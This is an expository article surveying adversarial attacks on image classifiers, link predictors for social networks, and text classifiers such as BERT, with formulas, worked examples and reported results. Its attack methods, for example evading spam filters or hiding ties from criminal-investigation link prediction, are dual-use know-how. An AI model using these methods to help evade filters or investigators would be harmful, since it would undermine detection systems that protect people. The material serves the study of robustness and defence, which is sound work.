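# Adversarial attacks beyond images: link prediction in social networks and natural language processing

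## Adversarial examples, link prediction and text models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model makes an error, although the correct answer has not changed. In the usual illustration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A person still recognises the panda, but an image classifier names some other animal. Other kinds of input can also be altered to mislead a model. A social networking site may run a model that estimates which members know each other, and a member who wants to keep a friendship private can add or drop other connections until the model rates that friendship as less likely. A spammer can reword a message until it passes a filter. The spam example predates the panda. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the idea to Dalvi and co-workers, who in 2004 described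 spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

### The image case

A classifier receives a digital image as a long list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel and colour channel, and a function $f$ turns that list into a label. The attacker looks for a change $d$ such that

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \|d\| \le \epsilon .$$

The norm $\|d\|$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Several norms are in use. The 2-norm is straight-line distance, the max norm $\|d\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and the 0-norm is the number of pixels changed. Each norm is a proxy for the real requirement, which is that the correct answer stays the same. The proxy is convenient for images because a picture of a panda still shows a panda after each pixel changes by one or two brightness levels, so nobody has to check that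 the correct answer is unchanged.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing, with every pixel still inside its valid range. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used a numerical optimiser to keep both the change and the network's loss on the chosen label small. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise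 with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people but left accuracy at 51%.

Finding that direction took Szegedy and colleagues an expensive optimisation for each image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$d = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

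Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, and $J$ for the cost, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the cost would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the cost. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice the attacker also clips the result to keep every pixel within the range an image file can store.

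Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because deep networks are too linear, not too nonlinear as researchers had suspected. Suppose a model computes a score $w^\top x$ from $n$ pixels, using weights whose average magnitude is $m$. If the attacker adds $d = \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$ to the image, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the score rises by 10, even though no pixel changes by more than a hundredth of its range. The small changes add up because they all raise the score, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel.

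With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger maxout network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. However, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, so the changes to the MNIST digits are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this value by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read the altered ones without difficulty. Their better-known demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, used $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

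These results are more than a decade old, and the models are no longer used, but researchers still study adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same panda example and the same small norm.

### Timing, access and transfer

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, so the trained model already contains the fault. The image attacks above are all evasion attacks. The two types are harder to distinguish in social networks, because the network is often both the training data and the input. If a member deletes a connection after a site has trained its model, the deletion is evasion, but it becomes poisoning if the site later retrains on the changed network.

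A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that the two are the same when a model has only two possible answers, as when it predicts whether a link exists. In link prediction, the useful distinction is between attacks that make the model miss a real link and attacks that make it predict one that doesn't exist.

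A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can compute the gradient in the formula above. A black-box attacker does not know them and can at best submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a bare label or a label with a confidence score. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box method that Papernot and co-workers devised for images. The attacker queries the target model, trains a substitute model on its answers, and carries out a white-box attack on the substitute. The attacker then submits the altered inputs to the real target, hoping that they work there too.

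Adversarial examples built against one model often fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it by altering digits until one network misclassified all of them, then testing other models on the same digits. Examples built against a network with two layers of 200 units caused a similar network, with layers of 100 units, to err 20.3% of the time. Examples built against the smaller network caused the larger one to err only 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so even 6.6% is a real effect. The highest rate against the smaller network, 48.1%, came from examples built against a heavily constrained linear model, but those examples carried more than twice the distortion. Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks that had no training images in common. A black-box attacker can therefore expect some success using a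 substitute model, though how much depends on the pair of models and on how visible a change the attacker will accept.

Such percentages need a common definition. The attack success rate is the share of attempted targets on which the attacker changes the model's answer as intended within the budget, the largest amount of change allowed. The rate depends heavily on that budget. Szegedy and colleagues let the change grow until the label flipped, so their attack succeeded every time by construction, and the informative number was the average distortion. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the budget $\epsilon$ in advance and counted errors. A raw error count also includes inputs the model would have got wrong without the attack, which matters little in their test of a model separating 3s from 7s, where errors rose from 1.6% to 99%, but a good deal for a model that was already mediocre.

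### Link prediction

A network consists of nodes, such as people, and links between pairs of them. Link prediction is the task of estimating which unobserved links already exist or will form later. Its most familiar use is the list of "people you may know" on a social networking site. Lü and Zhou (2010) explain in *Link Prediction in Complex Networks* that a site can recommend likely but missing links as promising friendships, and that users who find friends tend to stay. Biologists use the same methods to choose which pairs of proteins to test in the laboratory.

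Link prediction has an adversarial element in criminal investigations because suspects conceal their contacts and the police can follow only some of them. Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues (2016), in *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, used data from a real investigation. They studied the links that investigators had discarded as marginal, then looked for missing ties, assuming these would have the opposite features. *Machine learning partners in criminal networks* reports recovering missing partnerships in networks of political corruption, police intelligence and money laundering. *CrimeGraphNet* (2023), which applies a neural network to the problem, lists covert links, constant change and scarce, unbalanced records among the difficulties of working with such data.

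The simplest predictors rest on a similarity index, a formula that scores a pair of nodes from the network around them. Write $\Gamma(x)$ for the set of neighbours of node $x$, and $k_z$ for the number of neighbours of node $z$. The common neighbours index counts shared contacts:

$$s^{CN}_{xy} = |\Gamma(x) \cap \Gamma(y)| .$$

Two people with hundreds of contacts each will share some by accident, and the Jaccard index allows for this by dividing by the number of distinct contacts the two have between them:

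$$s^{J}_{xy} = \frac{|\Gamma(x) \cap \Gamma(y)|}{|\Gamma(x) \cup \Gamma(y)|} .$$

Zhou, Lü and Zhang (2009), in *Predicting Missing Links via Local Information*, introduced the resource allocation index. They imagined each shared contact holding one unit of some resource and dividing it equally among all its neighbours; the score is what passes between $x$ and $y$:

$$s^{RA}_{xy} = \sum_{z \in \Gamma(x) \cap \Gamma(y)} \frac{1}{k_z} .$$

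A shared contact who knows only a few people is thus strong evidence of a tie, and a shared celebrity is next to none. The Katz index looks further than shared contacts and adds up all routes between the two nodes, with longer routes counting for less:

$$s^{Katz}_{xy} = \beta A_{xy} + \beta^2 (A^2)_{xy} + \beta^3 (A^3)_{xy} + \cdots$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The entries of $A^l$ count the routes of $l$ steps between each pair of nodes. The damping factor $\beta$ must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$, or the sum grows without limit.

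To illustrate the four formulas, let $x$ have the neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let $y$ have $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$. The pair shares two of its five distinct neighbours, so the common neighbours score is 2 and the Jaccard score is 2/5 = 0.4. If $b$ has no neighbours except $x$ and $y$ while $c$ has 50, the resource allocation score is 1/2 + 1/50 = 0.52, nearly all of it from $b$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the two routes through $b$ and $c$ add 0.005 to the Katz score, and any three-step route adds only 0.000125.

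To test a predictor, researchers hide some of the known links, score every unlinked pair on what remains, and check whether the hidden links come out on top. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the predictor scores a random true link above a random absent one. In $n$ comparisons, if the true link wins $n'$ times and ties $n''$ times,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{n' + 0.5\,n''}{n} .$$

Lü and Zhou work through a network of five nodes with two hidden links and three absent ones. A predictor gives the hidden links scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and the absent ones 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In the six pairwise comparisons, the hidden link scores higher three times, ties twice and scores lower once. With each tie counted as half, the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

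The AUC measures the quality of the whole ranking, so it barely changes when an attack targets a single link. If a test hides 1,000 links and an attacker pushes one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC falls by at most 0.001, even though the attack has fully succeeded. The success rate is a better measure for such attacks. Precision, the share of correct predictions among the top $L$, is closer to what a user of a friend recommender experiences, since the site shows only the top of the list. A predictor with an AUC well below 0.5 can still be useful, because anyone who suspected the problem could reverse the ranking.

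Zhou and colleagues tested these formulas on six real networks without any attack. On a network of scientists who write papers together, common neighbours, Jaccard and resource allocation all reached an AUC of 0.933. On a map of internet routers, all three scored only 0.559, because 99.59% of the node pairs share no neighbour and so tie at zero. Lü and Zhou report 0.975 for Katz on the router network, with $\beta$ tuned to it. However, Katz requires the whole network, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes, which rules out the exact calculation for a site with millions of members.

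Newer predictors learn their scoring rule from data. They represent each node by an embedding, a vector of numbers, and place nodes that are likely to be linked close together. The score of a pair can then be as simple as the dot product of its two vectors. A graph neural network computes the embeddings in rounds. Each node starts with a vector that describes it, for example a member's age and interests. In each round, the network computes a node's new vector by averaging or adding its neighbours' vectors, multiplying the result by learned weights and applying a simple nonlinear function. After two rounds, a node's embedding depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after three, on nodes three steps away. Changing one link can therefore alter the embeddings of nodes that are not directly linked to either end. Training adjusts the weights until known links score high and absent ones score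 low.

### How a text model reads a sentence

A text model has to turn words into numbers. It first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has a position in a fixed vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues describe the most literal encoding, the one-hot vector. If the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens, each token becomes a list of 49,999 zeros and a single 1. The model then looks up the token's embedding, a much shorter, learned vector. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar embeddings, so "film" is near "movie" and far from "carburettor".

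The layers of the network then combine the vectors, so the representation of "good" in "not good" can differ from that of "good" alone. The output depends on the task. A classifier converts the final vectors into a probability for each label, such as "spam" and "not spam", or "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Other models return a score, for example for how toxic a comment is or how well an answer fits a question. A model that writes text produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and runs again. In each case the attacker controls the input text and wants to change the output.

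The embeddings are vectors of numbers, so a white-box attacker can compute a gradient for them just as for pixels. For technical reasons, however, attacks on deep text models only appeared around 2017, several years after the image results.

### Links and words do not come in fractions

A pixel can change from 0.500 to 0.507, but a friendship is recorded in the adjacency matrix as either 0 or 1, so raising an entry by 0.007, as a gradient step might, doesn't produce a valid network. In the small example above, the smallest change $x$ can make is to drop or add one link. If $x$ drops $b$, the common neighbours score falls from 2 to 1 and the resource allocation score from 0.52 to 0.02.

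The same is true of text. Adding a small vector to the embedding of "good" gives a point that, as Zhang and colleagues observe, usually corresponds to no word at all. The nearest real word may be "good" itself, which leaves the text unchanged, or a different word that any reader will notice. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that there is no obvious distance between two sentences to replace $\|d\|$, and no direct way to minimise such a distance by following a gradient. A small change is also not guaranteed to be harmless, since deleting "not" can reverse a film review. Attackers on text therefore usually try to preserve the meaning of a sentence. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) contrasts this approach with attacks on images, where the changes can go unseen.

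The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues combines thousands of tiny changes to an image that all shift the model's output in the same direction. Changes to links and words can't be tiny, because a link is either present or absent and a word is one word or another. The attacker's budget therefore limits the number of changes, and the attacker has to choose which few large ones to make.

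## Searching for an attack among links and words

The number of candidate attacks grows very quickly with the budget. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2018) uses a Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people and 88,234 links. The network has 4,039 × 4,038 / 2 = 8,154,741 possible links, and the attacker can flip any of them, removing it if it is present or adding it if it is absent. A computer can test eight million single flips, but there are about 33 trillion ways to flip two links and about $9 \times 10^{19}$ ways to flip three.

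Sentences have the same problem. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions of a text with $W$ words and $T$ possible substitutes for each word. In a 20-word sentence with nine substitutes per word, each position has ten options, including the original word, so the sentence has $10^{20}$ versions. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. If the attack can change at most two words, there are only 15,570 altered versions, but a limit of five words allows about 950 million.

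Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, write the attacker's problem as a maximisation. In the notation of the image attack, with $J$ for the cost (usually called the loss), it is

$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} J\big(f_\theta(\hat G), y\big),$$

where $\Phi(G)$ is the set of altered networks within the budget. The same expression covers sentences. In a poisoning attack the parameters $\theta$ also depend on $\hat G$, so an exact test of one candidate requires training the model again. For some predictors the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and attackers settle for a good set of changes instead of the best one.

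### Estimating the effect of a change

A white-box attacker can avoid testing every candidate by using the gradient to predict what each change would do. For a small change $d$ to an input $x$, calculus gives the first-order estimate

$$J(x+d) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J \cdot d .$$

Adding a link raises an entry of the adjacency matrix from 0 to 1, so $d$ is +1 for that entry; removing a link makes it −1. Write $g_{ij}$ for the gradient $\partial J / \partial A_{ij}$. The predicted effect of flipping the link between $i$ and $j$ is then

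$$\Delta J_{ij} \approx (1 - 2A_{ij})\, g_{ij} .$$

The gradient exists because a neural network multiplies and adds the entries of $A$ like any other numbers. The attacker computes the loss on the target link alone. To hide an existing link, for example, the attacker raises $J = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that link.

Some large gradients are useless to the attacker because they correspond to impossible changes. Suppose an existing link has a gradient of 0.8. Raising its entry from 1 to 2 would increase the loss, but nobody can add a link twice. Similarly, a negative gradient on an absent link would require an entry below 0. Chen and colleagues skip such links and choose the one with the largest absolute gradient among the rest. If the rest are an absent link with a gradient of 0.3 and an existing link with a gradient of −0.5, the attacker removes the existing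 link, for a predicted gain of 0.5. Each friendship also appears twice in the matrix, as $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$, so Chen and colleagues average the two gradients, which puts every link on the same scale.

For text, let $e_a$ be the embedding of the present word, $e_b$ the embedding of a possible substitute, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The swap changes the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, so

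$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g .$$

With two-dimensional embeddings, let "good" be (0.9, 0.1), "fine" (1.2, −0.3) and "decent" (0.5, −0.3), and let the gradient be (0.4, −0.2). Replacing "good" with "fine" changes the embedding by (0.3, −0.4), for a predicted rise in loss of 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. Replacing it with "decent" gives −0.16 + 0.08 = −0.08, so that swap should help the model. Because the estimate only compares real words, the attacker never chooses an embedding that falls between them.

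*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derives this estimate from one-hot vectors, representing a swap as a vector with −1 at the old token's position and +1 at the new token's. The attacker needs one forward pass to compute the model's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, those two passes provide estimates for all 999,980 single-word swaps.

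The estimate is fast but only moderately accurate, because swapping a token is not a small step. Ebrahimi (2018), in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, compared predicted and true increases in a translation model's loss after changing one character in every word of German sentences. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimate ranked the sentences perfectly. He also attacked a news classifier, once using estimates and once computing the true loss for each candidate. Both attacks fooled it on every sentence in the sample. Changing a single character was enough for 59% of sentences with true losses but only 34% with estimates. The attack with estimates needed about one more change on average but ran about 90 times faster, which makes it a good choice for an attacker who can make an extra change.

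### Two links that matter only together

The estimate can also miss an attack completely. Let $x$ and $y$ be two people with no link between them, and let a third person be a possible shared contact. Write $a$ for the link from $x$ to this person and $b$ for the link from this person to $y$, each 0 or 1. The product $ab$ is 1 only if both links exist, just as the common neighbours index counts a contact only if both people have it. Suppose a model computes the score

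$$z = 2ab - 1$$

and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With both links absent, $z$ is −1 and $p$ is 0.27. The attacker wants the model to predict a link between $x$ and $y$, and computes

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a} = 2b = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial b} = 2a = 0 .$$

The loss depends on $a$ and $b$ only through $z$, so its gradients are zero too, and neither link seems worth adding. But adding both moves $z$ to 1 and $p$ to 0.73, past the usual threshold of 0.5. Computing the exact effect of each link alone wouldn't reveal this either, because $z$ stays at −1 when the attacker adds only one.

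The estimate can also overstate the effect of removing links. If both links are present and the attacker wants to lower the score, each gradient is 2, so the estimate for removing both is a drop of 4 in $z$, from 1 to −3. Removing either link actually lowers $z$ to −1, and removing the other as well has no further effect.

Such interactions occur in real models. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) examined graph neural networks that classify nodes instead of predicting links. It found many pairs of links where flipping either one lowered the loss but flipping both raised it. For some single links, the gradient even had the wrong sign.

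### Greedy search

A greedy search makes the most promising change, recomputes all the estimates on the altered input, and repeats until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Recomputing prevents the wasted removal in the example. Once the attacker has removed $a$, the gradient for $b$ is $2a = 0$, so the attacker can use the next change elsewhere. Each change requires one forward and one backward pass. Chen and colleagues tested the benefit of recomputing with their iterative gradient attack (IGA) on a graph neural network trained on the Facebook data. The attack succeeded on 52.84% of target links when it recomputed after every change, but on only 15.05% when it took all its changes from a single gradient.

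Recomputing doesn't help with the pair of absent links, because both gradients are zero at the start and so don't favor adding either link. Beam search extends several partial attacks at each step and keeps the best $b$ of the results, where $b$ is now the width of the beam, not a link. Greedy search is beam search with $b = 1$. A wider beam can keep a change that looks second-best now but turns out well later. But it finds the pair of links only if one of them survives the first cut, which would take luck among eight million candidates because adding one alone gains nothing. With gradient estimates, a beam of width $b$ needs about $br$ forward and backward passes to make $r$ changes.

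For large networks, memory is also a problem. Most entries of an adjacency matrix are zero and need no storage, but the gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes. At four bytes per number, the full gradient takes about 65 megabytes for 4,039 people and 4 terabytes for a million. *White-to-Black* (2019) also points out that HotFlip learns nothing from the texts it has already attacked, so the attacker has to repeat the search for each new text.

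### Searching by queries

A black-box attacker has no gradient and has to query the model to measure the effect of each change. Yoo and colleagues score each candidate as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label, so the attacker needs confidence scores. If the model returned only a label, most single changes would not alter it, and the attacker could not tell which changes were helping until the attack had succeeded.

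In the 20-word sentence with nine substitutes per word, a greedy search by queries tests 180 swaps for the first change, 171 for the second, and so on, up to 1,890 queries if it changes every word. Ranking the words first takes fewer queries. The attacker deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. The attacker then tries each word's substitutes and keeps the best, starting with the word that caused the largest fall. TextFooler, a widely used attack, ranks words by deletion. The ranking takes 20 queries and the substitutions take at most 180, for a total of at most 200.

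The same approach works on links. The attacker flips one, checks the predicted probability for the target, and undoes the flip if it didn't help. One round over the whole Facebook network would take more than eight million queries, but Chen and colleagues noticed that the useful changes mostly involved one of the target's two ends, and only 8,074 other pairs include either end. Queries are also harder to make than for text. A spammer can run hundreds of drafts through a filter, whereas a member of a social network has to make or drop a real friendship before the site's model responds to it. A network attacker will usually need a copy of the network and a substitute model, and then has to rely on the attack transferring to the site's model.

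Gradients reduce the number of queries an attack needs, even when the attacker could do without them. Ebrahimi tried to make a translation model drop a chosen word from its English output. For German sentences, the attack with gradients changed 1.9 characters on average in its successful attempts and used about 1,900 queries per attack, compared with 6.5 characters and 7,800 queries without gradients. This comparison overstates the benefit of gradients, because the attack without them made random changes and didn't rank the options first.

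### Searching with a population

Greedy and beam search build an attack one change at a time. A genetic algorithm instead starts with a population of complete attacks, each a full set of changes within the budget. It scores them, keeps the better ones, and combines pairs of them into new attacks (crossover). It then randomly alters a few of the changes (mutation) and repeats the process. For text, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes one kind of crossover that picks each word at random from either of two parent attacks, and another that cuts both parents at a point and joins a piece of each. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but moves each member towards the best version it has reached so far and the best that any member has reached. Both methods need only the model's scores, but they need a large number of them.

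Yoo and colleagues compared these methods on the same task, with the same substitute words and no limit on queries. The model was BERT, a language model from 2018, trained to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews, and the substitutes came from WordNet, a database of synonyms. The table's limits for the 20-word sentence follow from their descriptions of the algorithms, with populations of 60 run for 20 rounds. The measured averages come from reviews of varying length, and a search stops once it succeeds, so the two query columns don't match.

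| Search method | Most queries, 20-word example | Success on Yelp reviews | Average queries on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 200 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | 1,890 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | 13,860 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | about 10,800 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | about 216,000 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The genetic algorithm used more than five times as many queries as greedy search and did slightly worse. Particle swarm had the highest success rate but used about 120 times as many queries as ranking by deletion. Ranking contributed little here, since taking the words in random order succeeded 53.9% of the time. The choice of substitutes mattered more than the search method. Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews when the substitutes came from similar word embeddings and on 93.2% when they came from HowNet, another database of word meanings. A new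 search method's success rate therefore means little unless the older methods were tested with the same substitutes. A looser set of substitutes also allows more rewrites that change the sentence's meaning.

Population-based search has done better on networks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues store each attack as a list of links to flip, so memory grows with the budget rather than with the square of the number of nodes. In node classification, their genetic algorithm lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. They think an older genetic attack on networks did worse than gradient methods largely because of its loss function and mutations. Their algorithm uses the model's accuracy directly as the score, and its mutations only select links with at least one end among the nodes under attack.

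In the two-link example, restricting the search to links that involve $x$ or $y$ makes a successful pair much easier to find. Suppose that any of the other 4,037 people could be the shared contact and that none of them is linked to $x$ or $y$ yet. Two links drawn at random from the whole network have about a one in 8 billion chance of connecting $x$ and $y$ through a third person. If both links must involve $x$ or $y$, the chance is one in 8,073. A population of a few thousand random pairs from this smaller set therefore has a fair chance of containing such a path. A greedy search would not begin one, because the first link alone brings no improvement.

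## Hiding a relationship from predictors that count shared friends

Attacking a similarity index requires no gradients and often no search, because the formula is short and public. Two papers from September 2018, by overlapping teams, studied how people could use this to hide a relationship. Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks*, consider an analyst who has observed part of a network and an attacker who can delete up to $k$ of the observed links. (Kai Zhou, the first author, is not the Tao Zhou who helped devise the resource allocation index.) The attacker tries to minimize the total similarity score of the target links, weighted by their importance. Deleting a link can mean ending a friendship or just hiding it from the analyst, for example by not phoning someone. Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Tolerance of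 Link Prediction Algorithms*, describe a seeker who ranks all pairs of people with no visible link, and an evader who adds or removes up to $b$ links so that the undeclared ties rank low.

Hiding the relationship doesn't end it, so the correct answer is still "linked" and the altered network is an adversarial example. The people hiding it may be gang members or ordinary people who want privacy. Either way, they have to do more than leave the tie undeclared. *Target Defense Against Link-Prediction-Based Attacks via Evolutionary Perturbations* (2018) points out that link prediction may still disclose a sensitive link after the data owner has removed it from the published network.

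### One hidden tie

Suppose Ana and Ben have a relationship that neither has declared. Ana's visible friends are C, D, E and F, and Ben's are C, D, E, G and H. They share three of six distinct friends, so their Jaccard score is 3/6. C has 2 friends (Ana and Ben), D has 10 and E has 50, so their resource allocation score is 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/50 = 0.62. The table shows how various changes would affect these scores.

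| Change | Common neighbours | Jaccard | Resource allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Ana drops C | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Ana drops E | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Ana drops F | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Ana and Ben both drop C | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Ana befriends K, whom Ben doesn't know | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Ana befriends G | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | above 0.62 |

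Dropping F raises the Jaccard score, making the tie easier to detect, because F was a friend Ana did not share with Ben. If Ana and Ben both drop C, the second removal partly undoes the first by raising the score from 0.33 to 0.40, since C is then no longer a friend of either. The choice between C and E does not affect the Jaccard score, but it greatly affects the resource allocation score.

Waniek and colleagues prove that when one person drops a shared friend, the pair's score does not rise under any of nine local indices, which look only at the two people's immediate surroundings. This needs a proof because most of the nine divide by some function of the two friend counts, and a removal also shrinks that divisor. The hub promoted index, for example, divides the number of shared friends by the smaller of the two friend counts. When Ana drops C, her score with Ben goes from 3/4 to 2/3. Subtracting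 1 from the top and bottom of a fraction $n/d$ cannot raise it if $n \le d$, which holds here because nobody has more shared friends than friends. The score can stay the same, though. If Ana's only friends were C, D and E, dropping C would change the score from 3/3 to 2/2.

The score can also depend on which person drops the shared friend. Under the hub promoted index, Ben should drop C, because that gives 2/4, compared with 2/3 if Ana does. The hub depressed index divides by the larger friend count, so Ana should drop C under that index, which gives 2/5 instead of 2/4.

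For a single tie, Zhou and colleagues show that an attacker can find the best deletions quickly under every local index they study. Three of the indices add up a contribution from each shared friend: common neighbours, resource allocation, and Adamic–Adar, which uses $1/\log k_z$ where resource allocation uses $1/k_z$. The attacker sorts the shared friends by how many friends they have and deletes links to the least connected first, here C. For the indices that divide by friend counts, the attacker deletes only links to shared friends and never both links to the same one. The attacker must then choose how many of the $k$ deletions to make at Ana's end and how many at Ben's, and there are at most $k+1$ ways to split them. The Salton index, for example, divides the number of shared friends by the square root of the product of the two friend counts. With two deletions, the score falls from 0.67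 to $1/\sqrt{2 \times 5} = 0.32$ if both are at Ana's end, and to $1/\sqrt{3 \times 4} = 0.29$ if there is one at each end.

### Many ties at once

The problem becomes hard when a group has many ties to hide. Suppose Ana also has undeclared ties with Ivo and Jan, and Ben has one with Ivo. For simplicity, suppose each of these four pairs, including Ana and Ben, has only one shared friend, the same outsider, W. Every hidden tie then has a common neighbours score of 1, which falls to 0 if either person drops W. If Ana drops W, the scores for her three ties fall to 0. Ben and Ivo still share W, so one of them has to drop W too.

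To hide every tie with as few deletions as possible, the group needs the smallest set of people that includes at least one person from each hidden tie. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Zhou and colleagues show that any vertex cover problem can be put in this form by turning each node of a given network into a person who knows W and each link into a hidden tie. Then $k$ deletions can bring every score to zero exactly when some $k$ nodes touch all the links. A fast method for finding the best attack would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, which nobody has found a way to do. With small additions to the network, the same proof covers the other local indices.

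A gang that wants to hide every tie among its members has an easier task. Under common neighbours, an outsider whom five members know is a shared friend for ten pairs of members. When the first member drops the outsider, four of those pairs lose a shared friend. The next drop affects three pairs, then two, then one. Each outsider adds separately to the total number of shared friends across all pairs, and each further drop of the same outsider lowers that total by less. The gang can therefore make whichever deletion lowers the total most at each step. Zhou and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for common neighbours, Adamic–Adar and resource allocation when all the ties matter equally.

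Waniek and colleagues prove that the evader's problem is NP-complete even with one hidden tie. This doesn't contradict the easy case above, because their evader wants a low rank, not a low score, and can only add links in the network they construct for the proof. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same score as many other pairs, each made up of Ben and someone else. Ben can befriend certain go-betweens, each of whom knows exactly three of those other people and doesn't know Ana. Befriending one gives Ben a new shared friend with all three, so three pairs overtake Ana and Ben in the ranking. To push the hidden tie down as far as possible with $k$ new friendships, Ben needs $k$ go-betweens whose groups of three together include all of those people. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the 3-set cover problem, which is also NP-complete. The proof shows that it is hard to lower a tie's rank by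 raising other pairs above it, but leaves open how hard the problem is for an evader who removes links.

### Katz and commute time

Indices that use the whole network are harder to attack. If Ana drops C, D and E, every local index gives her and Ben a score of zero. But if F and G know each other, the route Ana–F–G–Ben remains, so the Katz score stays slightly above zero and the pair still ranks above all pairs with no route between them. Any link in the network may lie on a route from Ana to Ben, so the attacker can no longer restrict the search to links with shared friends.

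Zhou and colleagues prove that finding the link deletions that most reduce the Katz score is NP-hard, even for one target link. Among all connected networks on a given set of people, the Katz score of two of them is lowest when the network is a single chain with those two at the ends. Deciding whether deletions can produce such a chain means deciding whether the original network contains a path between the two that visits every person exactly once, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian path problem.

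The same argument applies to the average commute time, the expected number of steps a random walker takes to get from one person to the other and back. Commute time is a distance, so the attacker wants to increase it. It equals twice the number of links multiplied by the effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between the two people if every link were an identical resistor. Deleting a link raises the resistance but lowers the number of links, so the commute time can rise or fall. For a fixed number of deletions, the commute time depends only on the resistance, which is highest for the single chain.

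The proof compares only connected networks, so it applies only to an attacker who has to keep the network connected. In the network that Zhou and colleagues construct for it, one end of the target link has a single visible link, and deleting that link would immediately bring the Katz score to zero. Ana could likewise bring her Katz score to zero by dropping all four of her friends, if she were willing to lose F as well.

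### The greedy guarantee

An attacker who can't find the best set of deletions efficiently can still use greedy search. How well this works depends on a property called submodularity. Let $F(S)$ be the reduction in score from deleting a set of links $S$. The function is submodular if a deletion never gains more after other deletions than it would have gained before them:

$$F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T \cup \{e\}) - F(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T .$$

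Deletions under common neighbours fit this definition because once Ana has dropped her link to C, Ben gains nothing by dropping his. Additions can have the opposite effect, with one new link making another more useful, as with the two absent links that greedy search missed earlier.

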